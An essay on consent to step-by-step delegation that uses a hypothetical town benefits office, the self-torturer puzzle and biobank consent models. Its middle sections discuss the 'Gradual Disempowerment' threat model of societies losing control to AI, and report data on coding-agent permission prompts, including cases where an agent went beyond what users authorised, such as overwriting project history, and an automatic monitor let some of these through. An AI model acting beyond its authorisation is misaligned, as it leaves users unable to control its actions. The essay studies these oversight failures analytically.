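Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, denied that every turn is worth taking. If a thousand turns take the self-torturer from comfort to agony, the turns must on average make him worse off, even if he cannot detect this by comparing adjacent settings. He should weigh that undetected harm against the $10,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, suggested instead that he has an aim with no sharp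 boundary, such as a reasonably pain-free life. No single turn defeats this aim, but enough of them will. He may therefore take many turns but must stop at some point, although nothing determines exactly where.

Quinn's solution works least well when the later steps are unknown. The man can try setting 200 before he commits to it, but the town cannot try a successor system that does not exist. The town will also learn things along the way, such as how often the system makes mistakes, so it may have honest reasons to revise its plan, whereas the man would have no excuse for revising his. The town can still adopt a cruder plan based on something it already understands. It might decide never to have fewer than twelve caseworkers who regularly decide claims by hand, even when one of the last twelve retires and a replacement looks like a waste of money.

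The advice to count hidden losses applies better to the town. The office could record how many days its staff would need to clear a week's claims without the system. One retirement would barely change the figure, but ten might double it. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account probably fits the town best, because "able to take the decisions back" is an aim with no sharp boundary. Any line the town draws will therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and people find it easy to move such a line by one more step.

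### A small risk taken ten times

The man with the dial knows that he cannot turn back, but a town may not know when it has reached that point. Suppose that each step on a delegation path has a 5% chance of causing lock-in, perhaps because it leads the last person who understood the old records to leave. If the chances are independent, the probability that the town can still refuse after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of lock-in is therefore 23% after five steps, about 40% after ten, and 64% after twenty.

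The office could put "5%" in all ten letters, and every letter would be accurate. If nothing has gone wrong before the tenth step, the risk at that step is still only 5%. Residents would not see the 40% risk over the whole path unless somebody calculated it for them. To keep that risk down to 5%, the office would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.5%.

The 5% is invented, and the total depends on the assumption that the risks are independent. If lock-in depends entirely on one clause in the original supplier contract, ten steps may be hardly riskier than one. If the risk instead grows as staff leave, from 1% at the first step to 10% at the tenth, the total is about 43%, and the first letter would look even more reassuring.

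### "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control through steps like these, even if no AI system plots to seize power and no one chooses the result.

The argument starts with why institutions now serve people reasonably well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or buying elsewhere, and institutions also need people. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms depend on workers and customers. States depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, institutions will depend less on people. The deliberate controls will weaken too, because strikes achieve little when the strikers' labour isn't needed.

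Most of the choices that lead there are sensible. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to firms that do not. A state that keeps human officials for everything may fall behind its rivals. People stop training for work they expect AI to do, so fewer of them can do it, which strengthens the case for automation. At the benefits office, this would mean that nobody applied to become a caseworker.

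Measures against the problem can also make it worse. Suppose voters accept automation on the understanding that the state will tax AI profits and share them out, and later they approve the payments. As with the two drugs, each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave voters dependent on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich states as a warning of how such governments treat their citizens. A follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, observes that people tend to answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to culture, and so on. Each answer is fair on its own, but they all assume that some other institution still needs people.

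Life might be comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage with less crime, better services and regular elections, in which politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and even what the law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanent disempowerment, which also requires losing every realistic means of getting that influence back. A society could therefore have very little say over its direction without yet being locked in, and it might still be able to give or refuse meaningful consent.

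The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, raises the main objections. It argues that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages, so income from AI will flow to them, and governments can tax any money that AI systems somehow earn for themselves. People with money will still decide what culture gets made. It is also hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would lose power if truthful, superintelligent advisers were warning them about it. The post concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

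This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does much less to show that people consented. If power ends up with a few dozen owners and officials, everyone else has still lost their influence, and they didn't agree to lose it to those people any more than to machines.

The post also argues that gradual problems leave time to respond, because people will understand the danger far better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help. This would be reassuring if the ability to respond stayed constant, but the original argument is that it shrinks. The two sides disagree, in effect, about the 5%. Waiting to see is reasonable if each step carries almost no risk of lock-in, but it uses up the chances to act if the risk is appreciable. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence, such as tracking AI's share of the economy and the complexity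 of legislation, but neither they nor their critic has an estimate of this risk.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to the gradual scenarios. In them, every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back, whereas in history people have organised against technologies, quarrelled over them and changed course. He borrows an image from a history of warfare, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He offers his historical comparisons only as illustrations and lists lock-in among the forces at work, so he doesn't guarantee that resistance would succeed. But if he is right that people will resist, an institution that presses ahead anyway can't cite its progress as evidence that everyone went along.

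### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Programmers already consent to AI actions one step at a time, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rise to 97%.

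Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. A second AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

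Anthropic was about to make the automatic check its default setting, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a made-up environment where they had nothing to lose, and someone guarding her own files would probably do better than 13.6%. These facts account less easily for the decline over a session, which suggests that asking more often can leave a person with less real control even though she has given more permissions.

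Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap must arise because a plan is easier to improve on than a file listing. But unlike the separate requests, a plan also shows where a series of actions is going.

Many users no longer answer permission requests one at a time. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that approved some kinds of command in advance, and for most of them the rule allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each action but interrupt it more often when something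 looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention if they are still watching what the agent does.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It notified users who had not chosen a setting and switched them to it. The benefits office took its second step for much the same reason, because caseworkers were changing so few drafts. The evidence supports Anthropic's decision on safety grounds, but it doesn't establish that users consented. O'Neill warns that people who fail to object may not have noticed or understood. This matters little for a programmer who can switch back with a keystroke, but a benefits claimant cannot undo the office's change.

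The automatic check can also misjudge what the user has authorised. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the failures that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as covering the action. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had not mentioned. Engineers tried rewording the check's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

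### Approving a range of actions

Most people want options between approving everything and approving nothing. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about everyday tasks, such as booking travel or coping with distress. Each person rated nine tasks from a set of 45, one from each area of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. For mental health and emotional support, the share wanting none was 31.8%.

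The survey concludes that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted the system to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The written answers support this conclusion only in part. About a quarter asked for both help and independent action, but just 8.8% explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted somewhat more of that task automated. Perhaps this is because enthusiasts try AI first, but if using AI makes people want more automation, each step of delegation makes the next one easier to accept.

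Security researchers Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They think a single act of consent suits AI agents badly because one instruction sets off many actions. For example, an agent that fails to book a table at one restaurant has already given that restaurant the user's address before it tries the next. They expect constant requests for consent to fail too, as cookie banners have, and suggest that an agent might ask only when it departs from its expected course. They leave open how large a departure should prompt a request.

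Armesto and Kolb offer a way to draw that line with what they call a delegation envelope, a range of actions that a person or institution approves in advance. An action falls inside the envelope only if it serves the task as specified, relies on permitted evidence, uses a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The more serious the action, the surer the agent must be that it meets all four conditions. In their example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone, and may place a hold on a seat, if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200. It has to ask if the flight is international.

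A limit on each action does not limit the total. If the meeting moved ten times, the agent could add $2,000 to the cost of the trip while staying within its limit every time. Armesto and Kolb therefore also require rules for whole sequences, such as rules on cumulative risk and the order of actions. For the benefits office, one rule might let the system renew unchanged claims but leave every refusal to a person. Another might require that twelve caseworkers keep deciding claims by hand whatever else changes. The second rule protects residents against the combined effect of the steps, which care over individual claims could not do.

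The proposal, from two people at a software company, is so far conceptual and has no experimental results. They acknowledge that an action can be authorised under a bad policy. An institution can also widen an envelope step by step, just as it can extend a delegation. If the $200 fare limit rose by a tenth every year, it would reach about $520 after ten years without anyone having voted for that amount.

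### Marriages and careers

One could reply that this asks too much of consent. A woman who starts as a trainee nurse at twenty and runs a hospital at fifty never agreed to the thirty years in between, and could not have described them beforehand. She accepted a job, then a course, then a promotion, each time knowing roughly what she was taking on and free to refuse. It would be strange to say that she did not consent to her career. People who marry go further and commit to a future that neither can foresee. If repeated, informed and revisable choices are not enough for consent to a long course of life, nobody has ever consented to one.

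O'Neill's own work lends this some support. *Some limits of informed consent*, her later paper, calls completely specific consent an illusion and recommends procedures that let people control how much they are told and withdraw their consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* similarly accepts that people can't be expected to understand everything about an act they permit.

Much of the reply is right. People can consent to the service they have now if they could still refuse it, whatever they agreed to in the first year. The contented residents can do this after twenty years. Biobanks that ask donors for consent again when research plans change rely on a similar idea.

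But some marriages go wrong in this way. A wife agrees to a joint bank account, then to a move away from her friends for her husband's job, and later to give up her own work. Each request is reasonable, and she is happy to say yes. If he now controls all the money she has and she has nobody nearby to turn to, she has not consented to being controlled, and a list of the things she agreed to would not prove that she had. The nurse could have left at fifty about as easily as at thirty, but each concession made it harder for the wife to refuse the next, as each step does for the resident.

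The reply therefore works for a delegation path only while refusal remains a real option. People must also compare their present situation with where they started, as well as with the previous step. At setting 600 the self-torturer will happily go on to 601, but if asked to compare 600 with 0, he would see at once how much worse off he was. Every few years, the office could ask residents whether they prefer the present service to the original, as well as to last year's. It would have to start asking while it still employed people who could restore the original service.

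## Is it better to consent once in broad terms or to be asked again at each change?

An office that keeps asking residents what they want has to decide how often to ask and how much each answer should cover. Biobanks have struggled with this since the 1990s. They store blood, tissue and health records that many research teams can use, often for decades. UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, according to *The research relationship* (2025), a study of its participants' views on consent.

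Biobanks enrol donors before anyone has planned most of the research. Researchers may use the samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, as Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*. Nobody could have told a donor in 2008 about a study first proposed in 2023, just as nobody can tell a benefits claimant at the first step which rules an AI system will write at the fourth. A biobank could try to contact every donor again before each study, but this would be expensive, and some donors would have moved away, lost the capacity to decide, or died.

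### Five ways to ask

Medical researchers traditionally ask for specific consent, which covers a single study described in advance. Broad consent is given once and covers a wide class of future uses, under stated limits and oversight. Blanket consent sets no limits, although Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, find no agreed standard for telling it apart from broad consent. Tiered consent lets donors choose among categories of research when they enrol. With dynamic consent, researchers stay in contact with donors, usually through a website, so that donors hear of new uses and can change their choices. Meta consent, proposed by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, lets donors choose how researchers should ask them in future.

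| Model | What the donor does |
|---|---|
| Specific | Reads about one study and agrees or refuses, then does the same for the next study |
| Broad | Agrees once to a class of studies under stated rules, and may withdraw later |
| Tiered | Ticks categories at enrolment, such as cancer research but no commercial research |
| Dynamic | Logs in, reads about new studies, and accepts, refuses or changes earlier choices |
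| Meta | Decides for each category whether researchers should ask every time, ask once, or stay away |

Under meta consent, a donor might want to hear about every study with possible military uses but give a single broad consent to publicly funded health research.

Some people use "dynamic consent" to mean the website, and others use it to mean a rule that donors must approve every study. A biobank could run the website without adopting the rule.

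### The case for asking once

The bioethicist Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent in an influential 2006 paper, *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?* They considered it valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors may withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies. One of their arguments is that if an adult wants to help with research that nobody has designed yet, officials who forbid it because she knows too little are restricting her autonomy. In *Critique of the motivation for dynamic consent to biobank research* (2016), Segerdahl reports another common defence, that donors do agree to something specific because they agree to the framework of rules that governs the research.

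Mikkelsen and colleagues rely more on the source of the risk. In the TGN1412 trial the danger came from the drug, so volunteers needed to hear about that drug. Once a biobank has a donor's blood, further studies pose almost no physical risk to her. The main danger is that someone leaks or steals information about her. That risk depends mostly on the biobank's security and sharing rules, which apply to every study. A form that described only one study would therefore leave out most of what she needs to know. A biobank that asks only once can also spare someone to explain the form to each donor in person.

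Donors may object to a study even if it poses no danger to them. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a woman who permits cancer research on the assumption that it will not involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes an important technique in the field, and the biobank lets researchers use her sample for cloning because nobody recorded her assumption. Mikkelsen and colleagues use this example against tiered consent, but a broad consent form could miss her objection just as easily.

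They therefore accept broad consent only if it is also "deep". The consent form must name the biobank's guiding values and the research it excludes. A reviewer must decide whether each new study falls within what donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. The biobank must also write to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about recent and planned work. If it stops writing, their consent is no longer valid. Bioethicists at a workshop organised by the US National Institutes of Health reached a similar position, according to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University. They thought broad consent was reasonable, and often the best option, if the biobank also has a system for approving future research and keeps in touch with donors as far as possible.

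Wiertz and Boldt think the argument about risk undervalues self-determination, because people may want not only to avoid harm but also to decide which research they support. The criticism is fair, and deep broad consent only partly answers it. The woman who objects to cloning would learn about it from the yearly letter and could leave, but the letter might arrive after the research had begun.

### What the Havasupai signed

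A dispute in Arizona shows how badly a broad consent form can go wrong. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a Grand Canyon tribe with a high rate of diabetes. About 100 people signed a form allowing the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". According to *Health Law* (2011), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, most of the signers had not finished high school, and many spoke English as a second language. All of them believed they were giving blood only for research on diabetes.

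The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for, and went on to other work. In 2003 the tribe learned that researchers had also used the blood to study schizophrenia, the tribe's origins and its degree of inbreeding. Members sued, saying that these studies went beyond their consent. The trial court ruled against them for failing to follow the state's rules on giving notice of a claim, as Judge Johnsen describes in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation* (2008). The appeal court revived the case, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* reports that the board paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples. No court decided whether the consent had covered the extra studies.

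Stanford Law School concludes that the wording of the form would have permitted the studies of schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. That seems right for schizophrenia, which is a behavioural disorder, but not for the tribe's origins, which are not a disorder. Even though the wording allowed research on schizophrenia, none of the signers had it in mind. The researchers knew that they were asking people with little schooling, often in a second language, so they had good reason to doubt that the signers understood the wording as broadly as the researchers did.

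A right to withdraw would not have helped people who did not know about the schizophrenia research. A yearly letter of the kind Mikkelsen and colleagues require might have helped, if its language was plain enough, because the tribe would have heard about the new studies while the researchers were still planning them, or at least much sooner than it did.

### Does broad consent dilute consent?

The Norwegian ethicist Bjørn Hofmann thinks broad consent should not be called consent. In *Broadening consent* (2009), he argues that the three conditions Mats Hansson and colleagues set either forbid nearly all biobank research or protect nobody.

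Researchers cannot guarantee that their handling of information will keep it harmless when they do not know what they will one day be able to learn from it or who else will want it. After the murder of Anna Lindh, Sweden's foreign minister, investigators identified her killer using a biobank of samples that people had given for medical screening, not to help the police.

Donors can use a right to withdraw only if they know they are enrolled, and ethics boards can fail too. A Norwegian project on childhood diabetes tested newborns for genes linked to the disease. Children who had the genes were to provide monthly stool samples for three years and remain in the study for fifteen. A regional ethics committee approved the project, but it broke the national rules on genetic testing, which came to light after parents raised concerns.

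Hofmann's dilemma is too strict if safe handling only means taking reasonable care, as it does for hospitals and banks. The examples still seriously weaken the case for broad consent, because its defenders ask donors to accept less information in exchange for protection by a board, and the board in the Norwegian project did not provide that protection.

Hofmann also objects to the word "consent", which has such standing in medical ethics that people tend to think everything is settled once someone has obtained it. Hansson and his co-author Gert Helgesson had argued that researchers could sometimes use samples given for cancer research in other work, since the donors had not refused. Hofmann replies that if Hansson and Helgesson agreed to have £900 taken from their bank account for cancer research, that would not let anyone take £9,000 on the ground that they had shown a positive attitude.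 This is a good reply to anyone who wants to exceed the limits on a consent form, but it does not count against a broad form whose limits the biobank respects.

Hofmann would let people authorise future research even if they know little about it, as long as a third party assesses it and they can withdraw. He returned to the idea in *From consent to authorization* (2024). Calling this authorisation rather than consent may make a practical difference, even though defenders of deep broad consent want much the same protections. A benefits office that holds signed "consents" might well stop checking whether its system works well. If the forms said "authorisation, subject to yearly audit", a missing audit would be harder to overlook.

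### What the law allows

Both American and European law allow broad consent to research. The revised Common Rule lets American researchers ask for broad consent to store identifiable samples and use them in later studies. The form must describe the kinds of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies that follow. It must also warn donors that they will not be told the details of each study and that they might have refused some of the studies, unless the researchers plan to share those details. If someone refuses broad consent, a review board may not waive consent so that researchers can use the sample anyway.

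A town could copy this unusually frank warning by telling residents in a letter that the office may later use AI in ways they would have refused. Residents would then know that the office was asking for permission to go against their wishes, even if they didn't know how it would do so.

*Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (2011) explains that American regulators have treated research on samples no longer linked to anyone's identity as outside these rules. It warns that enough genetic information may identify a person even without a name, and that results can stigmatise a whole group. Even if the Arizona researchers had removed every name from the Havasupai samples, a finding about inbreeding would still have applied to the Havasupai as a group.

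The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data protection law, opens with recitals that guide its interpretation. Recital 33 acknowledges that researchers often cannot fully specify their purposes when they collect data. It says that people should therefore be able to consent to certain areas of research, if the researchers keep to recognised ethical standards. Scholars disagreed about whether this covered broad consent as biobanks practised it.

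In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) says that researchers may rely on broad consent to an area of research if they add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. They may instead ask for consent to each project once its purpose is known, or combine the two methods. The EDPB adopted the draft on 15 April 2026 and opened it to comment until 25 June, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026). In an accompanying factsheet, the EDPB (2026) adds that researchers who want to reuse data collected for another purpose may presume that the new use is compatible with the old one. They still need safeguards and a legal basis, though that basis need not be consent.

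These permissions are for research, so a town that wanted AI to decide benefit claims could not rely on Recital 33.

### The case for asking again

Supporters of dynamic consent think biobanks settled for broad consent partly because they still used paper. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe a website or app where donors can see how researchers are using their samples, join new studies and change earlier choices. Encryption attaches each donor's choices to her data, so researchers abroad also know what she has permitted. *‘CTRL’* (2021) describes an Australian platform of this kind for genetic research, where participants can also choose which results to receive.

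The main argument is that autonomy continues after enrolment. A donor's circumstances and opinions change, as does the research. Under many existing schemes, she can only stay in or leave altogether. With a platform, the woman who objects to cloning could refuse that research and still support the rest. Kaye and colleagues think that donors with this option may be less likely to leave the biobank. Researchers could also contact donors more easily when a study falls outside the original consent, instead of asking an ethics committee to decide on their behalf.

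Three Norwegian ethicists, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, replied in 2013. As the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics summarises it, hundreds of thousands of people would spend the rest of their lives reading about planned studies of samples they gave decades ago. The three also worried that frequent personal contact would encourage donors to think the research was meant to treat them, and thought it would turn the ethical review of public health research into many private decisions. A donor can say whether she likes a proposed study, but she is poorly placed to judge whether its security measures are adequate.

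Kaye and colleagues answer that donors can choose how much contact they want. Someone who is tired of questions may give broad consent on the platform and ask for no updates. This deals with the burden on donors, but by allowing it Kaye and colleagues concede that broad consent can be good enough.

Bruns and Winkler (2024), in a paper also titled *Dynamic consent*, build on this point. They argue that if broad consent were too uninformed to be valid, a biobank would have to reject it even from donors who preferred it, as most German cancer patients did in a study they cite. If the problem is only that donors lack information, a biobank can tell them about every study without asking them to approve each one, and anyone who objects to a study can withdraw.

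Bruns and Winkler question the argument that donors should have more control. They imagine a donor called Melvin who lets one study use his genetic data but refuses another. He may have decided on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or refused because a woman leads the second study. They argue that respecting autonomy does not require researchers to act on every such choice, because only reflective choices are autonomous in the sense that matters.

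Melvin's case is a good reason for a biobank not to offer choices such as "only studies led by men", but it does not justify ignoring a refusal that the biobank has invited. A surgeon must not operate on a capable adult who refuses, even if her reason is silly. Likewise, the benefits claimant should not have to prove that she has thought deeply before she can ask for a caseworker. She may be right to distrust the system even if she cannot explain why.

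Mikkelsen and colleagues have a more practical worry about consent given at home. A nurse at a clinic can make sure that a donor has time and privacy, but nobody knows who is with her when she consents on a website. A claimant who answers on her phone may have a partner beside her who wants the quickest payment, and the office would see only that she had pressed "accept".

### Letting people choose how to be asked

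Meta consent seems to avoid the dispute by letting each donor choose the model of consent she prefers. Ploug and Holm argue that if we want to protect people's autonomy, we should also protect their wish to consent in a particular way.

Manson (2019), in *The biobank consent debate*, denies that biobanks owe donors a choice between broad consent and being asked again. Donors may want that choice, but a biobank doesn't have to provide it for that reason, any more than it has to provide a free laptop to a donor who wants one. Donors may also disagree about which form of consent is better, but people disagree about tax too, and nobody would settle that by letting each person choose a rate. A consent system has to serve patients who may benefit from the research as well as donors. Letting each donor choose, which is called meta consent, would probably be the most expensive system to run, because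 the biobank would have to track thousands of different arrangements and be ready to contact anyone who changed their mind.

The central step in his argument is that you don't wrong someone by declining his conditions and going elsewhere. Suppose you want to borrow a camera for a long trip, and the owner will lend it only if you call him before using it in the rain. You wrong him if you take the camera and don't call, but not if you tell him you'll be out of reach and ask someone else for one. In the same way, a biobank may offer everyone the same terms. Anyone who dislikes them can say no, and the biobank can recruit somebody else.

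Manson's argument works for biobanks because donors do not need them, but a claimant can get her housing benefit only from the town's benefits office, which has a duty to deal with her whether or not she likes its terms. So the argument gives the town no general right to offer AI decisions on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The town might still reasonably refuse to run fifty different procedures. It could offer a caseworker as the only alternative, which would meet most of the need at a fraction of the cost.

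### What donors want and what they do

UK Biobank recently had to find out whether the consent its participants gave fifteen years earlier allowed it to study tissue that hospitals had kept with their medical records, for example after a biopsy. Participants had agreed that it could use their records, but the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, noticed that the consent form did not mention tissue. UK Biobank's own survey had found that about half of respondents did not realise their records might include any. The regulator thought consent should ensure people are not surprised by how others use their contributions, and that UK Biobank might need to ask again.

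Researchers working for UK Biobank's ethics committee then held 12 focus groups with 94 participants. *The research relationship* reports that people supported the use of the tissue, whether or not they had known about it, and did not want to be asked again. They saw their original consent as the start of a relationship in which UK Biobank would make decisions about research and keep them informed. One participant predicted that if UK Biobank asked every time, "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK".

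The focus groups are decent evidence that many committed donors prefer to be asked once, but weaker evidence of what other people prefer. The participants had volunteered twice, first for the biobank and then for the discussion, and a member of UK Biobank's staff attended each group to answer questions afterwards. People who felt uneasy about the biobank had little reason to come.

*Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia* (2020) found that most respondents, unlike the German cancer patients, wanted to be asked for consent to each study. Preferences may also change. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (2021) cites evidence that the preferences people state when they enrol do not reliably predict their later opinions. That supports asking again at some point, even if people say at first that they would rather not be contacted.

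*Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) reports that several projects had tried dynamic consent over a twelve-year period. To judge such a programme, we would need to know how many people answer each request, how many ever change a choice, and how many drop out. Satisfaction is easier to measure but is less informative. A high approval rate is hard to interpret on its own, since people who see many requests may approve them out of habit, as programmers do with AI agents.

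The hardest problem is probably what to do when people don't reply. Manson imagines a biobank in which 30,000 people have chosen to decide on each study separately. Suppose 70% of them answer a particular request. If the biobank treats the other 9,000 as having refused, it loses nearly a third of its data, perhaps mostly from people who are old, ill or rarely online. If it treats them as having agreed, it is relying on broad consent and only notifying them of the study. Bruns and Winkler would be comfortable with that, since they favour opt-out systems, in which researchers may use people's data unless they object. Such a system would be risky for benefit claimants, because the people least able to deal with letters and websites are often those who most need the payment.

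### AI-assisted consent

AI could make repeated requests easier to understand. In 2025, Barnes and colleagues proposed "demonstrated consent." Each sample would have a digital token on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, showing where the sample was and what the donor had permitted. A language model would explain the research in words suited to the donor and answer her questions.

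Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, find the proposal promising but see several problems. Language models sometimes make things up, though less often when given the right documents. Dynamic consent systems often check participants' understanding with a short quiz, and it is unclear how a language model would judge understanding in conversation. If donors can see the permanent record only through the model, they cannot check it for themselves, which was much of the reason for keeping the record. People who already distrust medical research may also distrust a complicated AI system that asks for their permission.

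A commentary published alongside it, *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* by Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues, raises a legal problem. If the model explains a study differently to each donor, two people who press the same button may have read different explanations. The biobank's instructions to the model may be exact, but the donors never saw them. With the Havasupai form, everyone could at least go back and read the words people had signed.

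If the benefits office used the AI system to explain each new step, residents would learn about an increase in the system's powers from the system itself. The town could reduce this danger by having an outside auditor write one fixed text for everybody. The AI system could then answer questions about the text, and the office would keep a record of its answers.

### Both models at the benefits office

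To do this properly, the town could ask residents for consent once, as in deep broad consent, or before each step, as strict dynamic consent requires. Here is what the town would ask under each model at three of the five steps.

| Step | Broad consent | Dynamic consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: The system drafts decisions | "May the office use AI to draft and decide claims under rules that the council writes? A person will hear every appeal, you may ask for a caseworker, and an outside auditor must approve each change." | "An AI system will draft the decision on your claim, and a caseworker will read the draft. Do you accept this, or do you want the old procedure?" |
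| 3: The system decides all claims | No new question. The auditor confirms that the change is within the original consent, and the yearly letter explains it. | "The system will now decide all claims, and staff will hear appeals. Do you accept this, or do you want a caseworker to decide yours?" |
| 5: The system chooses its successor | A new question, because the original consent promised appeals to a person: "May the system choose its own replacement, with no staff left to decide claims or appeals?" | The same question, with no other procedure to offer anyone who refuses. |

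At the third step, broad consent is arguably better. The resident knew from the start that AI might decide claims, and she can still ask for a caseworker. Another consent form would add little unless the change brought a new kind of danger. It does for people with disability claims, because the evidence so far comes mostly from routine cases. The auditor could refuse approval until the office had tested the system on disability claims, which would protect them better than asking each of them to evaluate the error rates.

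The broad consent in the table does not cover the fourth step, at which the system writes the eligibility rules, so the office would have to ask again. But dynamic consent does not work well here either. A biobank can leave one donor's sample out of a study and use the rest, but a town cannot let each claimant decide which eligibility rules apply to her. Her refusal could affect the rules only as part of a decision by the whole town. Bruns and Winkler see a similar limit in medical research. A donor may want research as a whole to pay more attention to women's health, but her consent gives her control only over her own data.

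By the fifth step, residents face the same question under either model and can no longer usefully say no. Biobank donors are seldom in this position. Storing a donor's blood does not affect her ability to refuse the next study, so being asked in the twentieth year is as useful to her as being asked in the first. She can also usually leave without losing her medical care or anything else she depends on. For a benefits claimant, each step makes refusal harder, and refusing may delay money she needs now.

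Biobanks also have ethics boards that are independent of the research. Board members do not depend on a particular study for their information, and they can reject a study without closing the biobank. The town's auditor could fill this role in the early steps. But if the auditor came to rely on the system's own account of how the rules work, nobody independent would be left to decide whether a change fell within the consent.

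This difference undermines the argument about where risk comes from. Mikkelsen and colleagues can defend a single consent because the main risk to donors depends on how the biobank is run, which the form can describe. At the benefits office, the later steps remove the staff, appeals and council rule-making that a first-year form would have described.

A town could reasonably use broad consent for changes such as a new version of the software or a new kind of rent claim, as long as they don't affect who writes the rules, who can overrule the system, or what happens to someone who refuses. It should ask residents again before changing any of those. Residents would then face two or three serious questions over several years, few enough to read properly.

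The office would also need to ask earlier than it would under either model. It should put the fifth question to residents by the third step, while a refusal can still take effect. It could then tell them the cost of refusing, mainly the wages of the twelve caseworkers who would have to stay.

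## Does a right to withdraw make up for what could not be disclosed?

The office might reply that residents do not need to foresee the fifth step as long as they can leave when it comes. Suppose a resident accepts the AI system without knowing where it will lead. Each month she learns more about how it treats people and may go back to a caseworker. If she stays, she accepts an arrangement that she now understands, and if she leaves, the later steps no longer affect her. On this view, her freedom to withdraw matters more than her initial consent.

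A right to withdraw can make up for what could not be disclosed if people learn of a problem before the damage is done, and if leaving is then still easy enough to be a real choice. Many things that nobody can describe beforehand meet these conditions. For example, a lodger who doesn't know whether he will like a house can sensibly rent it by the month. Medicine often cannot meet both conditions, even though it takes the right to withdraw very seriously.

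### What patients and donors cannot take back

A biobank donor can stop taking part but cannot always take back what she gave. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* describes two ways to leave this British research programme. After a partial withdrawal, the programme stops contacting the donor and reading her health records, but it can still analyse what it already has. After a full withdrawal, it destroys her samples and data, except what it must keep for purposes such as auditing, but it cannot remove them from some research. UK Biobank also keeps and uses the samples and information it already has under "no further contact", one of its three withdrawal options.

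Withdrawal also binds only the biobank. In April 2026 UK Biobank found its participants' data, without names or addresses, for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The listings were removed, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. A participant who then withdrew could have stopped UK Biobank from using her data, but she could not have stopped anyone who had already copied it.

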